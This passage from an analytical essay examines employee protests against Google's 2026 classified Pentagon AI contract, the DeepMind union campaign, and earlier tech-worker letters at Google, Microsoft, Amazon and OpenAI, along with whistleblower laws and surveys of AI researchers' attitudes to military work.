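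The 2018 protesters had two months to build pressure after their letter became public, while the 2026 signers had almost no time. Managers may have contributed to the 2026 letter's delay. Throughout March, senior managers told Turner that Google's leaders cared about the same issues and would not sign an any-lawful-use deal. He wrote a memo explaining why he expected the leaders to sign anyway, but persuaded none of the managers. Colleagues who believed the assurances had little reason to sign a protest letter.

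### What the two contracts allow

Outsiders know the contracts only through leaks, published excerpts and company statements. Under Google's contract, its technology "is not intended for" and "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. Experts told Beatrice Nolan that this wording does not oblige the Pentagon to respect either limit. According to Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize*, the reported terms also give Google no "right to control or veto" the government's decisions on how to use its AI. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the think tank LawAI, reads the contract as requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that block a lawful use.

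Bullock thought OpenAI's contract gave some guarantee against certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance, and he saw nothing in it requiring the company to loosen safeguards. But outsiders had seen less of that contract than of Google's, and he warned that other clauses might undermine the guarantee. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Centre for the Future of Intelligence considered Google's terms "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence.

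Even under a ban on unlawful use, government agencies may legally buy personal data from commercial brokers and use AI to combine them into detailed profiles, which legal experts regard as mass surveillance in practice. The danger from autonomous weapons is less immediate. The DeepMind researcher said that today's language models are too large and slow to run inside a drone, and was more concerned that permissive contracts would become normal before more capable systems arrived.

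Better wording would also be hard to enforce. Turner guesses that Google supplies servers that run on the military's isolated network, so the company cannot see what anyone asks Gemini to do. If he is right, Google would learn of a breach only from a leak or from the military. A binding limit would still have some value, because a supplier that heard of a planned operation would have grounds to object, as Anthropic had.

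### Turner's campaign from the inside

Turner's campaign began over a different issue. In January 2026, Department of Homeland Security officers killed at least two people, and he learned that Google sold cloud services to the agencies involved. He wanted the company to stop the sales, but he rejected the usual methods because Google had already ignored a large petition on the subject and he doubted that it would care if 100 ordinary research engineers resigned.

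Turner thought that ten people who were very hard to replace, or perhaps just one, might succeed. Dean had publicly condemned one of the killings and had signed the Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge in 2018. In Turner's view, an any-lawful-use deal would oblige Dean to leave Google. Relying on one person also avoided the risk that, if several senior employees threatened to resign together, Pichai could offer some of them large retention bonuses, and the others would no longer know who was still committed.

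Turner also looked for support outside Google. On 25 February he attended a Paris conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which Stuart Russell helps lead. Yoshua Bengio's office told him it would not make a statement. Russell agreed to seek one from the association, and the audience supported the idea almost unanimously in a show of hands. The association's interim director promised to poll members, but the poll never took place, and neither Russell nor the association issued a statement. Over the next two months Turner sent further messages, asking among other things for private introductions to Google's decision-makers, and received no reply.

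On 17 March Turner had lunch with Dean and brought a 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight. The terms would have barred autonomous targeting without human control and the profiling of people who were not specific targets, while allowing uses such as missile defence. A seven-member review body, with two seats for the cloud division, would have advised on contracts and could have delayed a deal by up to ten days. Google's leaders could have overruled it, but a yearly report to all AI staff would have disclosed this. Turner designed the body so that managers could not quietly dismantle it, as he believed they had dismantled the 2018 principles.

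Dean did not take up the suggestion that he lead the review body. On 1 April Turner sent the proposal directly to Demis Hassabis, who referred him to two senior policy staff. They passed him to their subordinates, who seemed enthusiastic but said an answer would take months. Google signed the Pentagon deal before he received one. Turner left on 9 June, according to his shorter account, *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (2026).

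#### How far to trust the account

Where other records exist, they support Turner's account. The New York Times reported the petition to Dean and the Pentagon's doubts about Google, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket lists a brief that OpenAI and Google employees filed in Washington on 13 March. But Turner is judging people who opposed or disappointed him, and his essay does not include their side. He tells readers that they cannot verify his descriptions and should weigh them accordingly, and he declines to say what Dean told him at lunch.

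Turner's most important conclusion about Dean, that he never threatened to resign, is an inference. Turner would have expected such a threat to produce at least some binding limits in the contract. Yet he also accepts that the Pentagon would have refused the terms in his proposal, so Dean could have made the threat in private without changing the contract.

The campaign therefore never tested whether one irreplaceable person could stop the deal. Dean seems to have had at least some of the leverage Turner attributed to him. Pichai tried over several meetings to keep him and three other prominent researchers, but they left in August to found a company. Turner welcomed this as honouring the 2018 pledge, though he noted that no public information linked the departure to the Pentagon. The group said they were leaving for the fun and freedom of a start-up.

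### Resignations

By October three people had publicly tied their departure from Google to its military work, compared with about a dozen in 2018. They were Turner; René Mayrhofer, a director of Android platform security, who said that management had "lost its moral compass"; and Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind in London. According to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), Liguori used sick leave and holidays to stop working the day after Google announced the contract in April, and resigned in October. Her reasons also included Google's contract to supply Israel with cloud computing and AI. The count would not include people who left quietly over the Pentagon contract.

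Several better-known departures were not part of the protests over classified military contracts. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reports that in June Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer design behind modern language models, moved to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper moved to Anthropic. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in August to become its chairman. Beatrice Nolan's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026) attributes that month's upheaval to those problems.

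### Why Google yielded in 2018 but not in 2026

| | Project Maven, 2018 | Classified contract, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contract value | $15 million for Google over 18 months, with hopes of far larger contracts | No price made public; covers general-purpose models |
| Rival suppliers | Amazon and others had competed for the work | Seven companies, including Google, reached agreements |
| Government retaliation | None known | Anthropic designated a supply chain risk |
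| Job market | AI specialists scarce; technology workers generally in demand | Top researchers still scarce; layoffs across the sector |
| Internal channels | Company-wide social network and mailing lists | Social network and many mailing lists closed |
| Secrecy | Most staff unaware for five months; managers' emails then leaked | No internal announcement; classified use |
| Signatures | Over 4,000 | Over 600 at first, later about 1,000 |
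| Public resignations | About a dozen | Three by October |
| Outcome | Contract not renewed; AI weapons excluded until 2025 | Contract in force |

The threat of retaliation is the clearest difference between the two years. When Google signed, Lin had provisionally sided with Anthropic in San Francisco, but the Washington court had just refused to suspend the other designation. According to Beatrice Nolan, Google could argue that rejecting the clause carried significant legal and business risks. More than one contract was at stake, and in his March memo Turner pointed to Google's many government contracts and the antitrust pressure on the company. The protesters were opposing a new agreement, but refusing it would not have preserved the existing arrangement, because the Pentagon had given all its AI contractors until 8 July to accept the clause.

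Retaliation cannot fully explain Google's decisions, however. Google had removed its weapons exclusion in February 2025, a year before the government threatened Anthropic. By Anthropic's deadline, Google had also reportedly accepted "all lawful purposes" for the Pentagon's unclassified work and removed some restrictions on its models. The company was already moving towards military work, and the threat may only have made it less willing to bargain.

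The Pentagon could, in principle, replace Google more easily than in 2018. By early May it had agreements with seven AI companies, according to Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026). But replacing a supplier takes time, and the military continued to use Claude in the war with Iran after its talks with Anthropic had collapsed. Turner accepts that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, would have supplied its models whatever Google did. He argues that an early refusal by Google might have drawn OpenAI and Anthropic into a common front, which was also the hope behind the joint letter in February. OpenAI made that much harder by signing on the day of the deadline. Rivals were also available in 2018, so competition alone is a weak explanation for the change.

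Workers disagree about whether the job market weakened their bargaining power. Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven, told Beatrice Nolan that layoffs had reduced employees' influence and that companies hoped AI might replace engineers. DeepMind's union organisers believe its researchers are too scarce to lose. Both views can be right, because Google may find ordinary software engineers easy to replace and still pay heavily to keep leading researchers. It had spent more than $2 billion to hire Shazeer and part of his team. This did not help the protesters, because the colleagues who were hardest to replace never publicly threatened to leave over the contract.

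Because Google had closed its internal forums, Turner, unlike the Maven organisers, had to identify sympathisers from their reactions to a message and write to them individually. Some staff did not know that the April letter existed. The DeepMind researcher said that Google had never clearly told staff about the negotiations or the contract, and that its memo on responsible AI and military partnerships did not mention the agreement. Secrecy also kept outsiders from seeing anything like the emails that had embarrassed Google's managers in 2018. Fewer signatures could also mean that more employees now approve of military work or fear for their jobs, and it is impossible to tell from the number of names alone which reasons apply.

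The table may also make the two outcomes look more different than they are. Google let the Maven contract expire rather than cancelling it, and announced that decision about nine months after winning the work. By the beginning of December, only seven months had passed since the 2026 agreement. Breaking a signed contract would defy the Pentagon much more openly than declining to renew one, so the next renewal would be a fairer test of the employees' influence.

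### Management's case for the contract

Hassabis has argued that Google needs to work with governments so that democratic values prevail. He believes he can do more for safety by taking part in decisions than through formal structures. Turner replies that one can accept the first argument and still refuse some uses. For example, Google could have offered to help with missile defence while ruling out autonomous targeting without human control. Turner regards the contract as evidence against the second argument because it contains no binding concession to the employees who raised ethical concerns.

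The strength of management's position depends on the terms Google could have obtained. If the Pentagon would not have agreed to stronger limits, the company had to choose between weak limits and refusing the contract, which other suppliers were ready to take. But OpenAI appears to have obtained a firmer guarantee on domestic surveillance, which suggests there was some room to bargain, at least in February and March. None of the published accounts explains why Google accepted weaker terms.

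Google can also cite its internal reviews. The company withdrew its bid for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review, and Turner acknowledges that some reviews therefore affect its decisions. But reviews work best when reviewers know what the customer intends to do. Under the classified contract, Google does not choose the uses and may never learn of them, so reviewers cannot weigh benefits against harms case by case.

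### The union campaign at Google DeepMind

Some staff in London concluded that petitions were no longer enough. In April, as reports of the coming deal spread, DeepMind employees in the Communication Workers Union voted 98 percent in favour of seeking recognition, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. Headlines saying that DeepMind had voted to unionise overstated the result, because only existing union members took part. On 5 May the employees asked Google to recognise that union and Unite as representatives of at least 1,000 staff.

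Their demands went beyond the Pentagon contract. They wanted Google to stop the Israeli and American militaries from using its AI and to restore its promise not to make AI weapons or surveillance tools. They also wanted an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds. Organisers considered "research strikes", in which staff would withhold work likely to improve products such as Gemini. Google defended its military work, saying it was "proud" to support national security, according to Truthout's *Google AI Workers in UK Launch Union Campaign*.

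Talks on voluntary recognition failed, and on 12 November the two unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that settles disputes over union recognition, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). They asked it to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, whose result would bind the company. A union official accused management of treating the talks as an administrative exercise, while Google DeepMind said that it had acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides. As of 1 December the ballot had not yet been held. Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026), a sympathetic newsletter article based on interviews with Liguori and two anonymous employees, reports that the vote would cover about 1,200 staff and that organisers hoped more than half would take part.

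The campaign's clearest gain so far came from Liguori's resignation. When she left, she published DeepMind's employment contract for researchers, which forbade them to express negative opinions about the company for the rest of their lives. She said she had found no other frontier developer with so strict a clause. DeepMind is now looking to amend existing contracts, and employees told Steinhorn that the bad publicity may also have made managers more cautious towards the union. If the contracts are amended, former employees will be freer to describe what the company does, but they still won't be able to reveal classified work.

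Winning the ballot might not give staff a say over military contracts. Management argues that the union could negotiate only over pay, hours and holidays, and Semafor also reports that British law limits unions to matters such as working conditions. An individual right to refuse a project could perhaps count as a working condition, but a ban on selling Gemini to the Pentagon almost certainly could not. To win such a ban, organisers would have to rely on the threat of a strike or on Google's fear of losing researchers.

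## Employee letters at other companies: a comparison

Two petitions at one company are too few to show how often employee letters work. Technology workers have also written to the managers of Microsoft, Amazon, GitHub and OpenAI, and researchers have catalogued these letters and other protests.

### What the catalogues record

Most researchers rely on the archive of Collective Action in Tech, which listed 506 actions by technology workers from 1969 to 2022. In *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2024) explain that they built it by searching a newspaper database for articles in which a word such as "petition" or "strike" appeared within 25 words of one such as "employee". An action qualified if at least two current or recent technology workers took part, they raised the issue beyond their own group, and the issue mattered to a wider public. The archive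 excludes video games and digital media.

The archive would miss a petition that managers settled quietly before any reporter heard of it. The search covered only English, and 58 percent of the actions up to 2020 took place at seven American companies. Members of the public have submitted only about 5 percent of the entries. The archive is also a campaigning project, whose maintainers, including Tarnoff, want to build a "counter-power" to the technology and AI industry. That does not make the entries wrong, but they are not a random sample.

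Nedzhvetskaya and Tan found that 25 of more than 300 worker actions from 2010 to 2020 directly involved AI, and ten of those opposed specific corporate contracts. They also classified the workers' grounds for claiming a say. Some workers said that an AI system harmed them personally, and others that they knew its dangers from working on it. Those who protested at Google, Microsoft and Amazon over military, immigration and police customers claimed control over the product of their own labour. The signers were mostly telling managers what they did not want to help build, so their letters relied less on expert authority than the researchers' campaign against autonomous weapons did.

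Boag, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability*, divided the archive's 139 entries on ethical issues up to 2021 into 150 separate actions. Letters and petitions were the most common, with 73, compared with 13 assemblies and 11 protest strikes. The researchers found no strike by a majority of any company's staff.

They also noticed that vocal minorities of 1 to 3 percent of a workforce won some of their demands in 2017 and 2018, but that companies then learned they could sit through a round of bad press and wait for a letter to be forgotten. Some of the organisers interviewed for *The Future of Tech Labor* have drawn a similar lesson and want more militant unions, despite the higher risks.

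Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide*, also argues that successes have become rarer. He blames retaliation and new contract clauses that prevent a company from cancelling because of pressure from its workers. He searched American newspapers up to March 2025 for actions at Google and Microsoft, including those by individuals, and identified 153 actions from 11,859 articles. These included 33 leaks, 33 quiet internal protests, such as petitions, and 25 lawsuits. Reported actions peaked in the late 2010s, but he could not tell whether workers had protested less since then or newspapers had covered protests less.

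Neither study measured a success rate. The archive lists single actions rather than whole campaigns and often omits the number of participants, so the claim that letters once worked and now fail is based on well-known examples.

A fall in the number of letters could also mean that workers had turned to other methods. The archive's keepers gave this explanation for a decline in 2021, when a record number of technology unions formed in the United States, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why the balance of power in tech is shifting toward workers* (2022). Tan, Luka and Mazo (2025), in *Unlikely Organizers*, found that social activism at a company made labour activism there more likely six months to a year later. They think protesting together builds solidarity and brings workers into conflict with managers. If so, a letter that fails may still help a union form, although unpopular managers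 could provoke both the letter and the union.

### Google's censored search engine

In August 2018, two months after Google gave way over Project Maven, The Intercept revealed that the company was building Dragonfly, a search app for China that would hide results the government censored. About 1,400 employees signed an internal letter asking for more transparency and a role in ethical reviews. In November a public letter, which eventually had several hundred signatures, asked Google to cancel the project. Jack Poulson, a senior research scientist, resigned over Dragonfly and said he knew of about five people who had done the same.

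Pichai told Congress in December that Google had no plans to launch a search engine in China, and in July 2019 another executive told the Senate that the company had terminated Dragonfly. Abdalla counts this as a victory for the workers, but others were also pressing Google. Senators from both parties had demanded explanations, Vice President Mike Pence had publicly called on Google to stop, and Amnesty International was running its own campaign. There was also no sign that the Chinese government would have approved the app.

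Google's privacy staff had a more direct influence on Dragonfly than the signers. The Intercept reported in December that Dragonfly's engineers had relied on search queries from a Chinese website owned by Google, and that they lost access to this data after the privacy staff complained of having been bypassed. Reviewers whose approval a project needs are much closer to having a veto than petitioners are. If The Intercept is right, the privacy staff's objection may have hurt Dragonfly more than either letter.

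### Microsoft's headsets for the US Army

In November 2018 Microsoft won a $479 million contract to adapt its HoloLens headset, which displays digital images over the wearer's surroundings, for American soldiers. In February 2019 employees asked the company to cancel the contract, stop developing weapons and appoint an independent ethics board. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan record 290 signers, about 0.2 percent of Microsoft's more than 130,000 employees.

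Chief executive Satya Nadella refused within days, saying that Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect their freedoms. The company had told staff in October 2018 that they could ask to change projects if they objected to military work. That offer made the work easier to avoid but gave objectors less reason to resign.

In 2021 the Army agreed to buy headsets worth up to $21.9 billion from Microsoft over ten years. The project later ran into trouble because soldiers testing the headsets complained of headaches and nausea, and in 2025 Anduril, the defence start-up once linked to Maven, took it over. Microsoft left the programme, as the signers had wanted, but six years after their letter and for unrelated reasons, and Anduril continued the work.

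### Amazon's facial recognition for the police

Amazon sold Rekognition, its facial recognition software, to police departments. In May 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and dozens of other groups asked the company to stop selling it to governments. A month later about 500 employees, citing the ACLU's findings, wrote to chief executive Jeff Bezos asking Amazon to end sales to law enforcement and stop serving Palantir and other companies that worked for American immigration authorities.

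Amazon continued to sell its Rekognition software for two years, despite a letter from 45 researchers in 2019 and another internal protest about Palantir that July. In June 2020, after the police murder of George Floyd set off mass protests, IBM announced it would leave the facial recognition business. Two days later Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition for a year, and in May 2021 it extended the ban indefinitely.

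According to Boag and colleagues, years of research and campaigning had prepared a response that companies could adopt when the protests came. One study had found that commercial systems performed worse on women and people with darker skin, which gave the objection a factual basis. A research summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2022) also credits advocacy groups, workers, investors and the protests together. The dates fit this explanation, since the letter alone achieved nothing for two years and the 2020 protesters were demanding an end to police violence, not a ban on one product. But the employees were one of many groups involved, so their contribution is hard to isolate.

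Amazon granted only part of their demand, as the ban did not cover cloud services for Palantir. The ban is also company policy, which Amazon could reverse without breaking any law.

### Project Nimbus and the dismissals of 2024

In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government, including its military. That October, employees of both companies published an anonymous letter in The Guardian asking the companies to withdraw. More than 90 Google workers and 300 Amazon workers signed it. The reference list of *Design Concept* (2026) dates the letter 12 October 2021, although Reis places it in 2022.

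The companies did not withdraw. After Israel began its war in Gaza in October 2023, the No Tech for Apartheid campaign turned to more disruptive methods. On 16 April 2024 employees staged sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California. Google dismissed 28 people the next day and about 50 in all, by the campaign's count. Pichai told staff that the office was not a place to disrupt colleagues or debate politics.

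Google said that the contract was not directed at sensitive military or intelligence work. The company may also have had little freedom to leave the contract. In 2021 Israeli officials said that the terms prevented the two companies from shutting off services. In October 2025 The Guardian and its Israeli partners reported that, according to leaked documents, the companies could not restrict Israel's access even if Israel broke their terms of service. This is the kind of clause Abdalla describes. Under such a clause, yielding to employees would mean breaking the contract, which could cost more than the work was worth.

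### Microsoft's partial withdrawal in 2025

Microsoft employees made a similar demand in 2024, when they started the campaign No Azure for Apartheid to end the company's work for the Israeli military, which used its Azure cloud service. Microsoft dismissed Hossam Nasr, one of the founders, the day after he organised a vigil for Palestinians on its campus that October, according to *AI's Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*, an In These Times article openly sympathetic to the protesters. The company also dismissed employees who interrupted its fiftieth-anniversary event and Nadella's keynote speech in the spring of 2025. In May it said its reviews had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza.

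On 6 August 2025 The Guardian, working with the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls. Nine days later Microsoft commissioned an outside law firm to investigate. Protesters set up an encampment on Microsoft's campus and then occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith, and the company fired four more employees. On 25 September Smith announced that Microsoft had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services.

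The press investigation was the more immediate cause. A year of protest had produced only reviews that cleared the company, while the article led to a new inquiry within days and a decision within seven weeks. Smith thanked The Guardian and said that some of its sources had information Microsoft could not obtain because of its privacy commitments to customers. Microsoft also cut off only the services linked to the surveillance described in the article, and kept its other contracts with the Israeli military, which the protesters wanted it to end.

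Staff probably still had some influence. Their disruptions had made the subject embarrassing before the article appeared, and the occupation kept it in the news during the inquiry. The reporters used leaked Microsoft documents and interviewed people inside the company, so the employees who served as sources may have achieved more than those who protested. The effect on the surveillance itself is uncertain, because the Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had quickly moved its data and planned to store it with Amazon.

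### OpenAI's board and the threat to leave

Very few people resigned in any of the five cases. OpenAI's staff showed in November 2023 that a credible threat of mass departure can work, though their aim was to get their chief executive reinstated.

OpenAI's board, which controlled the company through a non-profit, dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. On Monday Microsoft, the company's largest investor, announced that it would hire Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman to lead a new research team. The same day OpenAI's employees published a letter demanding that the whole board resign and that Altman and Brockman return. The signers said they might otherwise move to Microsoft, which had assured them that it had jobs for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist,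 who had voted as a board member to remove Altman.

By Tuesday night the board had agreed to bring Altman back. Only one of the directors who had dismissed him, Adam D'Angelo, remained on the new board, so within two days the signers got almost everything they had asked for.

The November 2023 letter from OpenAI employees met almost every condition for success. The signers objected to a specific decision that four people had made and could undo, and a job offer from Microsoft meant they could leave without the usual sacrifice. Losing nearly all its staff at once would have destroyed the company, while replacing 700 people one at a time would have done far less harm. Managers also supported the letter, so signers ran little risk of punishment.

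Because signing was safe, the number of signatures probably exaggerates how many employees would have left. Some later said they had felt pressure from colleagues to sign. Staff also had a financial interest in the outcome, since investors were about to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at some $86 billion. But the board could not tell who was bluffing, and it could not have run the company if even half of the signatories had left.

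Investors also wanted Altman back, and Microsoft had a lot of money at stake, so the staff did not force the reversal alone. But investors had pressed the board all weekend without success, and it gave way only after the letter.

The dispute may not have been about AI safety. Emmett Shear, whom the board had named interim chief executive, said it had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. Helen Toner, one of the departing directors, later said Altman had given the board inaccurate information, including about the company's safety processes. Whatever the reasons, OpenAI had given a non-profit board power over the company so that it could overrule executives for the sake of the mission. The board used that power against the chief executive, and the employees' threat made its decision unworkable.

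### The right to warn

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked for OpenAI, and six signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report illegal conduct, while many of the dangers they feared were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

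- no agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no withholding of earned pay or shares as punishment for it
- an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and a qualified independent organisation
- a culture of open criticism that still protects trade secrets
- no retaliation against employees who go public with confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

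OpenAI had made the best-known concession before the letter appeared on 4 June. Its departure agreements had required employees to promise never to disparage the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later signed the letter, refused when he resigned that spring, although he expected this to cost him about 85 percent of his family's wealth. Vox reported on the agreements on 17 May. Altman said the next day that the clause embarrassed him, and within a week OpenAI had told former employees that it was releasing them from the promise and would not take their shares. OpenAI had also announced an anonymous hotline in March, after a law firm's review of Altman's dismissal.

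The letter therefore cannot have caused either change at OpenAI. One person's costly refusal and a reporter with the documents did more to bring the changes about, although people who later signed the letter had helped expose the practice. The letter may have had more influence on other companies. That July, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained similar clauses and said it would not enforce them.

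#### Whistleblower laws

The first legislation to protect AI whistleblowers also predates the letter. SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models, already included whistleblower protections when the state senate passed it on 21 May 2024. The same day, the Council of the European Union adopted the AI Act, which extended the EU's existing whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the act. In September more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign SB 1047, but he vetoed it.

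Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the vetoed bill, introduced SB 53 in January 2025 and kept the whistleblower section as one of its main parts. Newsom signed SB 53 that September, and it took effect in January 2026. The letter may have helped the section survive the veto by giving legislators a recent scandal and named people who could testify to the problem. But the section came from a bill that was advancing before the letter, so the signers at most strengthened an existing proposal.

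SB 53 grants some of what they wanted. A frontier developer may not use a contract or a threat of retaliation to stop certain employees from telling state or federal authorities about a catastrophic danger. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep whoever uses it informed about the response.

The law falls short of the letter's requests in two ways. It protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices a danger may not qualify. It also does not protect people who take confidential information to the press, although such protection was the letter's fourth and most contentious request. That gap matters in disputes such as the one over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026.

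### The cases against the predictions

The table rates these cases on the conditions expected to favour success. It also includes the value of the work, because a company is likely to resist harder when it has more to lose. The ratings are judgements, and some rest on little evidence.

| Case | Signers | Specific demand to one body? | Believable exit threat? | Could others do the work? | Value of the work | Outcome |
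|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Dragonfly, 2018 | About 1,400, then hundreds | Yes, in the second letter | Weak: about five resignations | China already had its own search engines | Uncertain, as Beijing had not approved it | Project ended |
| Microsoft, HoloLens, 2019 | 290 | Yes, with broader demands added | None visible | Yes, Anduril took over in 2025 | $479 million, later up to $21.9 billion | Refused |
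| Amazon, Rekognition, 2018 | About 500 | Yes | None visible | Yes | Not public | Refused for two years, then police use suspended |
| Google and Amazon, Nimbus, 2021 | Over 390 | Yes, though to two companies | Weak | Yes | About $1.2 billion, with limits on withdrawal | Refused; about 50 dismissals at Google |
| Microsoft and the Israeli military, 2024–25 | Over 1,000, by the organisers' count | One body, but a broad demand | Weak | Yes, Amazon | Not public | Services to one unit disabled |
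| OpenAI board, 2023 | Over 700 of about 770 | Yes | Very strong | No | Control of the company | Almost fully granted |
| Right to Warn, 2024 | 13 | No, four requests to all AI companies | None: most had already left | Does not apply | Cheap, except for public disclosure | Partly met, in part before the letter |

A believable threat to quit seems to be powerful. The one letter that carried a strong threat, at OpenAI, won faster and more completely than any other, even though the board had good reason to resist because yielding meant that most of its members lost their seats. But this is only one case, and companies gave way over Dragonfly, Rekognition and Unit 8200 without many resignations, so a letter can succeed without such a threat.

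Naming a specific decision and a single addressee helped less than predicted. The HoloLens and Nimbus letters did both, and the companies refused their demands. However, companies that faced broad demands granted the narrowest part. Microsoft cut off one unit of the Israeli military rather than all of it, and Amazon stopped serving the police but kept serving Palantir.

Whether another supplier could take over the work predicted what happened to it better than the company's response to its employees did. Anduril took over the Army's headsets and Unit 8200 reportedly turned to Amazon, so the military customers lost little. Dragonfly is the exception. Google was planning a censored search engine for a market that already had several, so its withdrawal left no gap for a competitor to fill.

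The value of the contracts explains the two clearest refusals, over HoloLens and Nimbus. Both prices were public before the companies answered, so nobody could have adjusted them afterwards to fit the result. Boag and colleagues report a similar rule from the labour organiser Jane McAlevey, that expensive concessions take a lot of power to win. In her examples, a vocal minority could win a campaign for janitors because the demands were cheap, while nurses who want more staff on each ward may have to strike. But Amazon has not published its income from police customers, nor Microsoft its income from Unit 8200, so the claim that companies gave up only work that brought in little money is plausible but untested.

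#### Pressure from outside

In the three cases where a company gave way on a product or customer, recent events outside the company had made it harder to refuse the employees. Pence and members of both parties had attacked Dragonfly, millions of people had marched against police violence, and a newspaper had published the details of Unit 8200's surveillance. These are dated events that an outsider could have recorded before the company decided, unlike a general estimate of reputational damage.

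Outside pressure does not guarantee success either. The war in Gaza brought Nimbus hostile coverage, but Google dismissed protesters. Boag and colleagues describe another failure at GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary where programmers store and share code. In 2019 hundreds of its employees, supported by more than 700 outside developers, asked the company to end a contract with the immigration agency ICE. GitHub kept the contract. It had tens of millions of users, so losing 700 would hardly have mattered.

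#### Were early letters more successful?

The comparison only partly supports the claim that letters used to work and no longer do. Google's record fits, since it yielded twice in 2018 and refused in 2024 and 2026. But Microsoft's managers were already ignoring petitions in 2018, when some 500 employees asked them to cancel a contract with ICE, and they made their first significant concession over military work in 2025.

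The Never Again pledge of December 2016, one of the early successes, may have been easier to win than it looks. In it, 2,843 technology workers refused to help build a database of people by religion or national origin. Boag and colleagues credit the pledge with prompting public commitments from companies including Facebook, Apple and Microsoft. The incoming Trump administration had raised the idea of a Muslim registry but never pursued it. Nobody had offered these companies a contract for one, so they gave up no business by refusing.

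The best-supported early gain came from a walkout, a stronger tactic than a letter. In November 2018 more than 20,000 Google employees briefly stopped work over the company's handling of sexual harassment, and in February 2019 Google stopped forcing employees to take their disputes to private arbitration. The walkout involved a demand about working conditions, a subject on which the law protects strikers.

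## Recruitment: surveys, resignations and job moves

In 2018 Google's protesters warned that military work would make the company lose recruits, and many later letters relied on a similar threat. How serious the threat is depends on how many AI workers object to such work, how many of them would give up a job over it, and whether they have anywhere better to work.

### What AI workers told pollsters

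*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey, conducted in September and October 2019, of researchers who had papers at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 3,030 researchers emailed, 524 (17 percent) answered at least some of the questions. Each respondent was asked about two of three kinds of military work, chosen at random, and rated how strongly they supported or opposed researchers in their own country doing it. Fifty-eight percent strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 20 percent for surveillance tools for intelligence agencies and 6 percent for military logistics.

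Respondents who opposed a kind of work then said what they would do if their own organisation took it up. Of those against work on lethal autonomous weapons, 75 percent said they would avoid the project, 42 percent would resign or threaten to, and fewer than 1 percent would do nothing. Those who would resign or threaten to made up 31 percent of everyone asked about the weapons, and those who would speak out in the media or online made up 25 percent.

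Of the same researchers, 38 percent strongly supported Google's decision not to renew its Project Maven contract, another 21 percent supported it somewhat, and 9 percent opposed it. Much of the profession evidently agreed with the protesters, although approving of another company's decision requires no sacrifice.

Workers in American companies were less hostile to the Pentagon. Aiken, Kagan and Page, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), collected 160 responses between March and May 2020 from people with AI skills at companies in six American cities. *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (2020) reports that about 38 percent of respondents felt positive about working on a Pentagon-funded AI project, 39 percent were neutral and 24 percent felt negative.

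They also ran an experiment in which each respondent read about one of five invented contracts. Of the 21 people offered a project to predict extreme weather for American disaster relief, 86 percent were willing to work on it. Of the 19 offered a project on augmented reality headsets for American soldiers, eight (42 percent) were willing. That project was much like the one that 290 Microsoft employees had protested against a year earlier. The gap between humanitarian and battlefield work was statistically significant, but a few more answers could have changed either figure considerably.

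The largest of the three surveys is *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence* by RAND, an American research institute that does much of its work for the armed forces. Between December 2020 and April 2021, it surveyed 1,178 software engineers at Silicon Valley companies, engineers at defence contractors and graduates of leading computer science departments. *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley* (Edwards, 2022) reports that at least a third of the respondents from three large software companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI. Yet nearly 90 percent of all respondents thought military force was justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies.

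### Why the answers differ

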